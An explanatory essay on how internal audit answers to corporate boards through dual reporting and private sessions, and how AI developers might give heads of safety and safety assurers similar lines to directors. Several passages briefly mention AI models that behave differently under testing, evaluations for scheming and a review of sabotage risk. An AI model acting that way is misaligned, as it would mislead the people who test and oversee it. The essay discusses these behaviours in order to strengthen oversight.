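# Dual reporting and private board sessions: internal audit as a model for heads of AI safety

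## How internal audit came to answer to the board

Internal audit is the part of an organisation that checks whether its governance, risk management and controls work, and tells the board what it finds. Its head, whatever the job title, is the chief audit executive. In most large companies, the chief audit executive reports to both the audit committee and an executive, an arrangement usually called dual reporting. The audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee financial reporting and auditing, approves the work and hears the results, while the executive deals with everyday matters such as expenses and leave. Dual reporting generally comes with private sessions, which are meetings between directors and the chief audit executive that no other executive attends.

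### What internal auditors do

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body founded in 1941, writes the profession's standards. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) divides internal audit into assurance and advice. Assurance is an evidence-based statement on whether controls are adequate, made by someone who did not do the work being reviewed. A control is anything people do to manage a risk, such as asking for a second signature on large payments or stopping programmers from approving their own changes to the payroll software. Advice includes helping managers think through the design of a new purchasing system.

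An assurance job starts from a criterion, such as a rule that every payment above a certain amount needs two signatures. The auditors collect evidence, perhaps a sample of last year's payments, and record a finding wherever practice falls short of the criterion. They report the findings, agree on remedies with the managers concerned, and later check whether the managers carried them out.

The external auditor, an outside accounting firm, has a narrower job. It examines the company's annual financial statements and gives shareholders an opinion on whether they are fair. Internal auditors examine accounting too, but also factory accidents, computer security, unreliable suppliers and anything else that might keep the organisation from meeting its objectives. Their reports go to directors and managers and normally stay inside the company. Most internal auditors are employees, so the people they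 examine may have a say in their pay and promotion.

The IIA defines objectivity as an individual auditor's unbiased attitude, and independence as the whole audit function's freedom from conditions that could bias its work. A circumstance that weakens independence, or seems to, is called an impairment. Reporting lines are mainly a way to protect independence. An honest auditor may stay objective under a hostile boss, but the board has no good way of knowing that.

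### Three lines and two superiors

At a publicly traded refrigerator manufacturer, for example, purchasing managers choose suppliers and sign contracts, so they are responsible for the risk that a supplier bribes a buyer or delivers faulty compressors. A compliance department writes the rules on gifts and competitive bids, watches the figures, and challenges the purchasing managers when something looks odd. Internal audit checks both groups. Its staff might review fifty contracts to see whether the buyers collected the required bids and whether the compliance department noticed any that were missing.

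This division of roles is the three lines model. The first line runs the activity and owns its risks, the second sets limits and monitors, and the third, internal audit, checks both. The IIA issued a revised version on 8 July 2026, and its *Statements of Position* page names the board as the main audience. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that internal auditors may advise managers as long as they do not take over managers' decisions. If the auditors at the refrigerator company had written the bidding rules, they would later have been auditing their own work. Some chief audit executives also run second-line departments, which the IIA accepts if the organisation puts safeguards in place.

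Suppose the chief audit executive discovers that the finance department recorded sales in December for refrigerators that didn't leave the warehouse until January, which overstated the year's profit. Her options depend on her reporting lines.

She reports functionally to the audit committee, whose directors approve her charter (the document that sets out the function's mandate, access and reporting lines) and her annual plan, receive her findings, and decide on her appointment and removal. She reports administratively to an executive, in this company the chief executive, who signs her expense claims, approves her holidays and checks that she follows the same personnel procedures as everyone else. She can therefore take the December sales to the committee without the finance chief's permission, and the finance chief cannot remove the subject from her plan or dismiss her for raising it. If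 she reported to the finance chief in both ways, the directors would depend on the person responsible for the figures to tell them that the figures were wrong.

The chief audit executive still needs an administrative line to management because audit committee members are part-time directors who meet several times a year, and they cannot process travel claims or settle questions about parental leave. The chief audit executive also needs a place among the company's managers to learn what is going on. However, an executive who controls small matters, such as how fast a vacancy on the audit team gets filled, keeps some influence over large ones.

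### Scandal and reform, 2001–2003

For much of the twentieth century, the chief audit executive commonly worked for the chief financial officer or the controller, the executive in charge of the accounts. This was reasonable while the job was largely to check the branches' ledgers and cash for head office, but it worked much less well when the problem was at head office itself.

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after concealing debts through partnerships run by its finance chief. It had also outsourced internal audit work to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited its financial statements. In June 2002, internal auditors at the telephone company WorldCom uncovered a fraud in which the finance chief, their superior, had taken part. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July 2002.

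The Act gave the audit committee much more power. Every member must be independent of management. The committee, rather than the executives, hires, pays and oversees the external auditor. It must also give employees a way to raise concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The Act requires the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify the company's financial reports, and management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the external auditor must give its own opinion on those controls.

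The Act contains very little about internal audit. Congress barred accounting firms from doing internal audit for companies whose financial statements they audit, as Andersen had done for Enron. It made no rule on whom the chief audit executive should report to, or on who may appoint or dismiss that person. In a March 2026 statement, the IIA (2026) complained that the law still does not formally define or recognise internal auditing, and asked Congress to add definitions of the function.

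The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) introduced the duty to have an internal audit function. American exchanges set governance rules for the companies they list, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The NYSE submitted its proposals on 16 August 2002 and amended them in April 2003 (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, 2003). Its stated aim was to help restore investor confidence. The SEC approved the final version on 4 November 2003.

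### What the New York Stock Exchange requires

In its final rules, the NYSE (2003) wrote, "Each listed company must have an internal audit function." The function exists to give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal control. A company may hire an outside firm for this work instead of setting up its own department, as long as the firm is not also its external auditor.

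Several other provisions connect internal audit to the audit committee, which must have at least three members, all independent. The committee's charter must include helping the board oversee internal audit's performance. When the committee reviews problems with the external auditor, they should also discuss internal audit's responsibilities, budget and staffing. The committee must also meet periodically with the internal auditors, separately from its meetings with management and with the external auditor, because the exchange thought such sessions might reveal problems that a joint meeting would not.

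The exchange has modest means of enforcing its governance rules. Each year, a listed company's chief executive certifies to the exchange that he or she knows of no violations. The exchange can publicly reprimand a company that breaks the rules and, in serious cases, suspend trading in its shares or delist it. It described suspension and delisting as steps to use sparingly because they hurt the shareholders the rules protect. Foreign companies listed in New York may instead follow their home country's practice on internal audit.

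The exchange required an internal audit function and separate meetings, but it did not require the chief audit executive to report to the committee. It also did not give the committee the power to appoint or dismiss the executive, although the Act had just given the committee that power over the external auditor. A company could keep its chief audit executive under the finance chief and still comply, so long as the committee oversaw the function and held its separate meetings.

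The requirement has hardly changed since 2003. It has moved from section 303A.07(d) to 303A.07(c) of the exchange's Listed Company Manual, but its purpose is the same and companies may still outsource internal audit. Some companies now have more time to comply. The 2003 rules gave a company up to twelve months if it moved its listing from another market, but gave no such allowance for internal audit to a company selling shares to the public for the first time. The exchange requested one in June 2013, and that August the SEC agreed to give newly public companies and spin-offs a year as well (SEC, 2013).

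In August 2026 the exchange proposed to make it five years. According to the blog post *IPOs* (Dunshee, 2026), the exchange reasons that newly public companies are already upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and that a new set of directors needs time to work out what sort of function would be useful. The exchange also argued that Sarbanes-Oxley came after its own internal audit requirement, which now only supplements the statute's protections. But the Act was already law when the exchange filed its proposal for the requirement, and the SEC approved the rule more than a year later. The Act does give investors some protection whether or not a company has internal auditors, though that protection is mostly about financial reporting, while the internal audit requirement extends to risk management in general.

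CFO Brew's *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition* reports that auditors mostly opposed the change. The IIA urged the SEC to reject it, according to Cohn's *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (2026). Auditors and the IIA both have a professional interest in companies hiring internal auditors early. The SEC did not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The one-year period stands unless the SEC approves the proposal.

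### Nasdaq's abandoned proposal

Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, has no internal audit requirement. The SEC approved new governance standards for both exchanges on the same day in November 2003, but Nasdaq's did not include such a requirement.

In early 2013 Nasdaq proposed requiring its listed companies to have an internal audit function too, but it withdrew the proposal after receiving comment letters, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013). Smaller companies in particular had objected to the cost. Nasdaq spoke at the time of revising and resubmitting the proposal, but it still has no such requirement. Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period* notes that many of the larger Nasdaq companies have internal auditors anyway. They have them by choice or because another regulator, such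 as a bank supervisor, requires them. The New York exchange has even used Nasdaq's position to argue for its own five-year proposal, since a company that dislikes the requirement can list on Nasdaq instead.

### Where the dual reporting line comes from

The internal audit profession created the dual reporting line, not Congress or the exchanges. The IIA published its current standards on 9 January 2024, and internal auditors have had to conform with them since 9 January 2025. The 52 standards are grouped under 15 principles and five domains: the purpose of internal auditing, ethics and professionalism, governing the function, managing it, and performing the work. Each standard has three sections. The first sets out requirements, using "must" for unconditional duties. The second describes preferred practice, using "should" and "may", and the third lists examples of evidence that an auditor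 could show to an assessor.

Domain III covers the relationship with the board, under three principles: the board authorises internal audit, the function is positioned independently, and the board oversees it. The central requirement, in Standard 7.1 on organisational independence, is that the chief audit executive reports directly to the board. The administrative line to an executive appears in the accompanying guidance on usual arrangements. None of this was new in 2024. Earlier editions already said that an organisation achieves independence when the chief audit executive reports functionally to the board, but the IIA now went into much more detail. BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* counts 22 pages for Domain III alone, against 25 for all the previous attribute and performance standards.

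Unusually, Domain III also includes "essential conditions", things that directors and senior executives need to do for internal audit to serve its purpose. BDO, an accounting firm, advises treating these as mandatory. But the IIA is a professional body with authority only over internal auditors, so it cannot compel a board that has never agreed to its standards. If a board declines to do its part, the chief audit executive can explain the consequences and document the departure. The standards also call for an outside assessment at least once every five years, and the assessor may report that the function does not conform. Such a report can embarrass a company, but nonconformance does not by itself break any law or listing rule.

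The definition of "board" is also loose. It covers a board of directors, an audit committee, a group of trustees or elected officials, or any other body with authority over governance. If an organisation has no such body, "board" means whoever acts as its highest governing authority, which could be the chief executive. In that case, internal audit reports to the chief executive both functionally and administratively, so the dual reporting is only nominal.

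### The same question at AI developers

At a company that develops advanced AI models, the safety head is the person who leads the safety work or administers the company's safety policy, under a title such as responsible scaling officer or head of preparedness. The job varies, but it typically includes having new models tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It also typically includes judging whether the safeguards are good enough and advising on whether to release the model. A warning from the safety head can delay a product that the chief executive is eager to ship, and the chief executive may also decide the safety head's budget, pay and future at the company. If directors hear about the tests only through the chief executive, they are in much the same position as an audit committee that hears about the accounts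 only through the finance chief. This raises the questions of whom a safety head should answer to and whether directors should regularly meet the safety head without other executives present.

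## Which safety job should answer to the board

A chief audit executive checks other people's work, whereas a safety head usually does much of the safety work herself. A developer that wants to copy internal audit's reporting lines must therefore first decide which safety job should have them.

An AI company could give its head of safety a dual reporting line, much as American banks do for their chief risk officers. It could instead give one to a separate head of safety assurance, who checks the safety work without running any of it, or to both.

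### Why auditors stay out of the work they check

A chief audit executive may take on another job when a regulation suddenly requires new controls, or when the company is too small to afford a separate compliance department. Under the IIA's Standard 7.1, the internal audit charter must then record the extra duties and their safeguards. If internal audit would normally review those duties, the company must have someone else review them, such as an outside firm that reports independently to the board.

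The conditions for temporary duties continue after the duties end. Suppose the chief audit executive at the refrigerator manufacturer runs the compliance department from January to June while the company looks for a new head of compliance. She must have a plan for handing the department back to management, and an independent third party must provide assurance on compliance during those six months and for 12 months afterwards. The IIA says 12 months may be too short in some cases and advises her to discuss this with the board and senior executives.

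If a chief audit executive audits a department she used to run, and it approved suppliers without checking them while she was in charge, she has to report her own mistake. The IIA says independence may be impaired when a chief audit executive supervises an audit of an area that she is responsible for, oversees or can significantly influence.

None of this binds an AI developer, which can choose its safety head's reporting lines. But its directors would still have the same difficulty, because a reporting line to the board protects the safety head from pressure by the chief executive without making her a neutral judge of her own tests.

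### What one safety head could credibly check

The head of safety at Brightwater, an invented AI developer, has eight duties. The table assigns each duty to one of the three lines and shows whether she could also give the board assurance on it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Duty | Line | Could she credibly assure it? |
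|---|---|---|
| Run tests for dangerous abilities | Second | No. She chose the tests and interpreted the results. |
| Build filters that block dangerous requests | First | No. Her own team designed them. |
| Interpret the safety policy | Second | No. She would be reviewing her own readings. |
| Approve releases | First | No. She made the decisions. |
| Lead the response to safety incidents | First | No. An incident may expose flaws in her filters or tests. |
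| Check that product teams keep to the conditions of a release | Second | Partly. She can report what the teams did, but not whether her conditions were strict enough. |
| Review how the security department protects model weights | Second | Yes, if she has no part in designing the protection. |
| Tell the board each year whether the safety programme works | Third | No. The programme is mostly her own work. |

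Some of these assignments are debatable. Testing is second-line work if the testers examine another team's model, but first-line work if the team that trains the model also tests it. Approving a release counts as first-line work here because whoever approves it decides to take the risk, though some people would call a safety sign-off a second-line check. Moving a duty between the first and second lines does not change the right-hand column, because she could not credibly assure it in either case.

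The yearly report is the most troublesome duty because in it a manager assesses her own department, and Brightwater's directors may mistake that for assurance. If Brightwater called her its chief audit executive and followed Standard 7.1, it would need outside assurance on nearly everything she does.

She could also hand her current duties to a successor and become head of safety assurance. If she moved on 1 March 2027, a rule modelled on the IIA's would keep her from assuring the dangerous-ability tests until March 2028. By then Brightwater would probably have replaced the models she tested, but it might still be using her test questions and her thresholds for what counts as dangerous. The board might therefore want a longer gap.

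### Dual reporting for the safety head

Even if she cannot give assurance, the safety head has a lot to tell directors. She is often the first senior person to learn that a new model can do something dangerous. Her position is similar to that of a bank's chief risk officer, who sets limits on lending and trading, measures the bank's risks and warns when they grow too large.

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company (a company that owns banks) to report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The officer's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the same two reporting lines at holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The risk committee must be independent,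 deal only with risk management, and receive the officer's reports at least once a quarter, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) already required.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, goes into more detail in its "heightened standards" for large banks. Under these guidelines, a chief risk executive sits one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee approves the risk executive's appointment, removal and annual pay. The risk department must tell directors about significant cases when its assessment differs from the chief executive's, or when the chief executive fails to follow the bank's risk rules.

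The guidelines cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets. To reduce the regulatory burden, the OCC (2025) proposed in December 2025 to raise the threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only the very largest banks covered. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in August 2026.

U.S. prosecutors may also consider compliance officers' access to directors when a company faces a criminal case. One of the basic questions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is whether a compliance programme has enough resources and power to work. To answer it, prosecutors may ask whether compliance staff report directly to anyone on the board or audit committee, how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers attend those meetings. Companies also use the guidance to judge their own programmes, according to *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation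 of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024). The questions don't oblige a company to arrange such meetings, but they give it a reason to, because its answers may affect whether prosecutors bring charges and on what terms they settle.

It is normal for people outside internal audit to have a line to the board. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, classes risk management, compliance and internal audit together as "control functions". Under its definition, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), all three have a responsibility independent from management.

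Dual reporting for the safety head also has practical advantages. The company already employs her, and the board could give her a second reporting line by passing a resolution. She can also warn directors at short notice, whereas an auditor might not look at a new model for months. If she concludes on a Tuesday that a model due for release on Friday gives too much help with growing pathogens, she can tell the directors on Wednesday.

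The drawback is that the directors would depend on her both for the facts and for judging how reliable they are. If her team's tests were too easy, she would tell the board in good faith that the model was safe, and her independence from the chief executive would not help. The board might be worse off than before if it took her direct reporting line as a sign that someone had checked the tests.

The bank precedent also fits Brightwater less well than it first appears. The OCC does not let executives of "front line units" oversee the risk department, and its definition of such units includes those that are accountable for a risk and provide technology services to other parts of the bank. A team that builds filters for the company's products looks rather like a front line unit. To resemble a chief risk officer, Brightwater's safety head would have to give up building filters, and probably leading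 the incident response and approving releases as well. She could still test models and advise on whether to release them. (Whether she should be able to block a release is a separate question.)

### Dual reporting for a separate assurer

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the best-known case for copying internal audit itself. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023; revised 2024) starts from the problem that directors depend on executives, who may tell them what the directors want to hear. A chief audit executive can tell the directors how far to trust a chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

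At Brightwater, for example, the safety head might report that a model offers little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A head of safety assurance might add that the testers had only two days and used an early version of the model. The directors need the second report to judge how much weight to give the first.

Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's tests might mislead it. The developer may never test for some dangerous abilities. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model often also built it, and they may play down bad results because they want to release it. Most tests also examine only what a model does, not why, so they would be unreliable if a model learned to behave differently under testing. Internal auditors could look for missing tests, compare predictions with later results, and challenge convenient interpretations.

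Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause work on a model if their safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people are meeting only the policy's formal requirements. Auditors could also give whistleblowers someone to approach inside the company, which matters when the information is too dangerous to publish.

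One of Schuett's examples is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Altman soon returned and most of those directors left. Schuett says it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed. That seems right. Auditors might have given the directors better information about safety work, but a dispute over trust between a board and its chief executive involves much more than that.

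Schuett concedes three limits. Auditors add friction and may delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the risk assessment. Senior managers can also capture an audit function through informal influence, even if it is independent on the organisation chart. Finally, an audit function depends on capable people who are willing to find fault, and few candidates know both AI and auditing.

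Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. He had no direct evidence from AI developers, because none of them seemed to have an internal audit function when he revised the article. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it. His argument about self-review is stronger than his evidence that internal audit works, and the argument applies to a safety head whether or not she also reports to the board.

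A separate assurer has a weakness that Schuett discusses less. If only the head of safety assurance can report directly to the board, the safety head still answers to the chief executive alone. The chief executive might not pass on the safety head's warning about a release, and the assurer, who stays out of the daily work, might not find it until after the release.

### What the assurer would do

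Schuett left open how such a function would operate from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, and divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels.

At the model level, auditors would check whether the tests for dangerous abilities are accurate and whether the filters work against determined users. They might also verify that the company released the same version it tested. At the level of the surrounding systems, they would look at who can use unreleased models, how well the company protects the weights, and whether its monitoring would detect misuse. At the governance level, they might search board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, or look for occasions when the safety policy stopped or changed a release.

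An audit at any one level can miss a lot. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies but failed to patch known weaknesses in its software. An auditor who read only the policies might have been satisfied. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but Gomez and colleagues expect the results to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

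This makes it hard to decide how often to audit. In many industries, auditors look at high-risk areas once a year. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. In November it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. An audit plan written that summer could have missed this change. Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits as a baseline, with more frequent reviews of the riskiest areas, and say the chief audit executive should revisit the plan during the year. After an incident, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software could continuously monitor some controls, such as access logs, but someone would then have to check the software.

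Six to eight weeks is still much too long for a dispute over a release planned for Friday. The assurer is better suited to questions that outlast a single release, such as whether the testing team usually gets enough time.

Auditors also need access to information, some of it very sensitive. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends to do, procedures show how it plans to do it, and interviews and incident records show what staff actually do. To judge the tests and filters directly, auditors need technical material such as test results, system logs and sometimes the weights, which could do great damage if misused. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting a few technical auditors examine this material in a secure room with no outside network connection, while the others see only ordinary company documents.

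Outside reviewers have already worked with restricted access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous, working from documentation without needing the weights. Apollo Research, another evaluator, got limited access for a set period to the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models while testing them for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). If auditors can't see enough to support a firm conclusion, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. Otherwise, directors might mistake a review of the paperwork for a test of the safeguards.

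### The case for both

The OCC gives both a bank's chief risk officer and its chief audit executive a protected route to directors, so the board can hear from both. It requires internal audit to be independent of the risk department as well as of the people who lend and trade. Internal audit must tell the audit committee about significant cases in which the risk department fails to follow the bank's rules, which lets the chief audit executive warn directors about the chief risk officer. The risk department designs the bank's framework for managing risk, but someone independent must assess the whole framework at least once a year.

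The European Union has adopted a similar division for AI. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". In Commitment 8, signatories undertake to define who is responsible for managing that risk at every level of the organisation, to give those people adequate resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code separates four responsibilities:

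- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. It can go to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It goes to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or head of product.
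- **Support and monitoring** includes conducting risk assessments. It goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be in charge of research, product development or other core business that may create the risks.
- **Assurance** means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's risk processes are adequate. It can go to a chief audit executive, for example, with help from an internal audit function or equivalent and from outside assurers as appropriate.

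Brightwater's safety head has duties under three of these headings. She owns risks when she approves releases and leads incident response, she supports and monitors when she tests models, and she attempts assurance in her yearly report. Brightwater could separate these duties by making the executives who run research and products responsible for releases, incidents and filters. The safety head would keep testing and policy, and a head of safety assurance would take over the yearly report.

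Commitment 8 does not firmly require signatories to hire an internal auditor. They may arrange the responsibilities to suit their structure, and smaller companies have simpler options. As Gomez and colleagues point out, signatories decide how to source and structure assurance under the Code. Developers may also decline to sign the Code and comply with the Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which says the Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026.

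With two lines to the board, staff would have to explain their tests to the safety head and again to the auditors. Directors would receive two sets of reports, possibly in different terms and with different conclusions. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which a board hears from so many uncoordinated checkers that it stops taking in what they say. He recommends that the checkers share definitions and thresholds, and combine their reports where they can. That would help, but the two heads should not have to agree before they go to the board. If the safety head thinks her tests are good and the assurer doesn't, the directors should hear about it.

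For a large developer of advanced models, both reporting lines seem worthwhile. The safety head's line lets urgent warnings reach the board without passing through the chief executive, and the assurer's gives the board an independent view of whether the tests are any good. The assurer should not report to the safety head, even for administrative matters. The IIA treats it as a possible impairment when auditors review a department run by the executive they report to administratively, unless that executive is the chief executive.

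### Are there enough people to do it?

The most practical objection to a separate assurer is that few people understand how to test an advanced AI model, and most of them already build or test models. If Brightwater moved two of its best testers into assurance, its checks would improve, but the tests being checked would get worse. The two testers would also be checking methods they had recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues accept that this could compromise the testers' independence unless the company imposes a cooling-off period, during which the new auditors stay away from their former work.

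In a co-sourced internal audit function, the company employs a chief audit executive, who is responsible for the charter, the plan and the reports to the board, and who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The permanent staff know the company and can check later whether managers fixed the problems. At an AI company, the specialists might spend a few weeks on a difficult question, such as whether the tests of a model's cyberattack abilities are hard enough, and the company could keep the most sensitive material in-house. The OCC similarly lets banks use internal audit, an outside party or both together for the yearly assessment of their risk framework.

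The shortage also matters much less for some audits than for others. An experienced auditor doesn't need to know how to train a model to find out whether the board saw the test results before a release. Computer security specialists can examine access controls and logs with their existing methods. Only audits of the models themselves depend heavily on scarce AI expertise. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days each for audits of cyber tests and filters, and 80 days for an audit of incident response. The total of 280 days is a little more than one person's working year. These figures are illustrative, and a real programme would cover more, but they suggest that the work would need a small team rather than a second safety department.

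Co-sourcing has its own difficulties. Gomez and colleagues offer the example of METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. The review relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions, with little direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. That protects secrets, but reviewers would struggle to catch a wrong answer that the company itself believes. The pool of outside specialists is also small, and developers already hire some of them to test models before release. An evaluator who helped Brightwater's safety head design a test in May should not assess that test for the board in September. The head of safety assurance would need to choose the specialists herself and keep a record of who had worked for the safety team.

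A young company might start with outside auditors and build its own team later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit work in 2018, then split it between outside auditors and its own staff, and did most of it in-house by 2024. An AI developer would have to be more careful about what it let an outside firm see, so it might limit the first audits to governance and basic security. In the meantime, it could give its safety head a reporting line to the board without hiring anyone, as long as the directors understood that nobody had yet checked her work.

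## Dividing authority between the board and the chief executive

If Brightwater's directors resolve that the safety head now reports to them, very little changes as long as the chief executive still sets her budget and pay and can dismiss her. The resolution has to state who holds each power. Internal auditors have faced the same problem, and their standards address each power separately.

### Who holds which power

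The table compares the 2024 standards with the OCC's heightened standards for large banks, set out in *Appendix D to Part 30* (2023). The board's powers in the second column come from the "essential conditions" in the 2024 standards.

| Power | Board, under the IIA standards | Executives, under the IIA standards | Audit committee, under the OCC guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Approves | Comment | Approves |
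| Work plan | Approves | Comment | Approves |
| Budget and staffing | Approves | Help to provide enough | Not among its listed approvals |
| Appointment | Authorises | Give input | Approves |
| Removal | Authorises | Give input | Approves |
| Performance review | Gives input | Decide | Not among its listed approvals |
| Pay | Gives input | Decide | Approves |
| Access to records and people | Supports it and asks about restrictions | Provide it | Must be open to the chief audit executive without restriction |
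| Everyday administration | Usually leaves it to an executive | Handle it | Oversees it, unless the chief executive does |

At the refrigerator manufacturer, the chief audit executive drafts the charter. The head of sales may argue that dealer discounts are too sensitive for auditors to examine, but the audit committee decides whether the charter covers them. If the committee approves a charter that does, and he still tries to keep her from examining them, the IIA counts that as a possible impairment.

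The audit committee also approves the internal audit chief's plan for the year, and she must tell the committee about any significant change. Without that rule, the finance chief could talk her into postponing the audit of year-end sales, and the directors might never notice. She must also give the directors the facts when she and the executives disagree about an audit and the disagreement could affect her work.

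The board approves the budget and a plan for staff and other resources. The chief audit executive has to work out whether she has enough people for the approved audits and tell the directors what a shortage would mean. The IIA wants them to discuss this at least once a year, preferably every quarter. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More with Less* (2026), a press release from the IIA's research partner, reports that 19 per cent of audit functions had budget cuts in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2024. Some of those cuts were probably sensible, but a committee that has to approve a cut can at least ask which audits it would eliminate.

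Directors who must authorise an appointment can veto a candidate, but they may not have much choice. If executives run the search and present a single finalist, the committee has no other candidate to compare. The IIA therefore suggests that directors consider reading résumés and joining interviews. When the job falls vacant, the board should name a temporary replacement so that executives can't weaken internal audit by leaving the post empty. The chief executive can argue for dismissing the head of internal audit, but the committee has to agree.

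Directors have much less say over her performance review and pay. The standard requires executives to ask for the directors' input, but not to follow it. Suppose she reports administratively to the finance chief and has just told the committee about the refrigerators that were still in the warehouse. In her review, he calls her uncooperative and proposes no bonus. The committee tells him that she did excellent work. He can still deny her the bonus and meet the standard's requirement on pay.

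Management has the final say over the person who runs internal audit, which is odd because the board evaluates the audit function as a whole. Directors approve the function's performance objectives every year and assess whether it met them.

The previous edition of the standards gave the board more say over the chief audit executive's pay. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024), which compares the 2017 and 2024 texts, shows that the 2017 edition listed approving this pay as an example of functional reporting, along with approving the charter, the plan and the budget. Because these were only examples, a board that left pay to management could perhaps still have claimed to be following the standards. The 2024 edition turned most of the examples into essential conditions, but reduced the board's role in setting pay from approval to input.

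At large banks, by contrast, the OCC has the audit committee approve the chief audit executive's annual pay and any salary adjustment. A proposed higher threshold would cut the number of banks covered by these rules from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026).

The bank rule suits a safety head better. AI developers often pay senior staff largely in shares, so whoever decides the size of her yearly grant could punish her severely while leaving her in her job. The committee should approve all her pay, including the shares, and none of it should depend on sales or release dates.

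The board and the executives are supposed to work together to give auditors access to any data, records, people and property they need. The IIA gives late information from management as an example of interference. If the auditors and the managers cannot resolve a restriction on an audit, the chief audit executive must take it to the board.

The IIA also advises companies to describe everyday administration in the charter, and its examples include the process for reviewing the chief audit executive's performance. A company that follows this advice closely could therefore treat her review as an administrative matter, like her travel claims.

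### Choosing an administrative superior

The IIA calls it leading practice for the chief audit executive to report administratively to the chief executive. This reporting line gives her access to senior managers and enough standing to challenge them. Reporting to another senior officer may work as well if the company adds safeguards, but she may then have to audit her superior's work. In the IIA's example, she reports to the finance chief and audits the treasury department, which he also runs.

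The IIA probably makes an exception for chief executives for practical reasons, since everything in a company ultimately reports to the chief executive and nobody in management would otherwise qualify. The chief executive still has a stake in what internal audit finds.

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) shows how far companies follow this advice. The survey ran from October to December 2025, and 370 heads of internal audit answered the questions on reporting lines. The table shows whom they report to administratively. The financial services group includes both listed and unlisted firms, and the other groups exclude financial services firms.

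| Type of organisation | Board or its committee | Chief executive or similar | Finance chief or similar | Other executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded | 2% | 9% | 78% | 11% |
| Privately held | Under 2% | 7% | 65% | 28% |
| Financial services | 4% | 47% | 21% | 28% |
| Nonprofit | 3% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| Public sector | 6% | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| All | 4% | 35% | 38% | 23% |

Outside financial services, fewer than one in ten chief audit executives at publicly traded companies follow the leading practice, and nearly four in five report to the finance chief. Financial reporting, which is normally the finance chief's responsibility, takes up 34 per cent of the average audit plan at these companies. The usual arrangement is therefore probably one that the IIA lists as a possible impairment. One reason for it may be that 80 per cent of these chief audit executives also run the company's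 Sarbanes-Oxley programme, which is largely about controls over the accounts.

Financial firms look quite different. Bank supervisors probably explain part of this, since the OCC allows only the audit committee or the chief executive to oversee a chief audit executive's administrative affairs. But about a third of the financial respondents work in insurance, and many of the banks are presumably too small for the OCC's rules.

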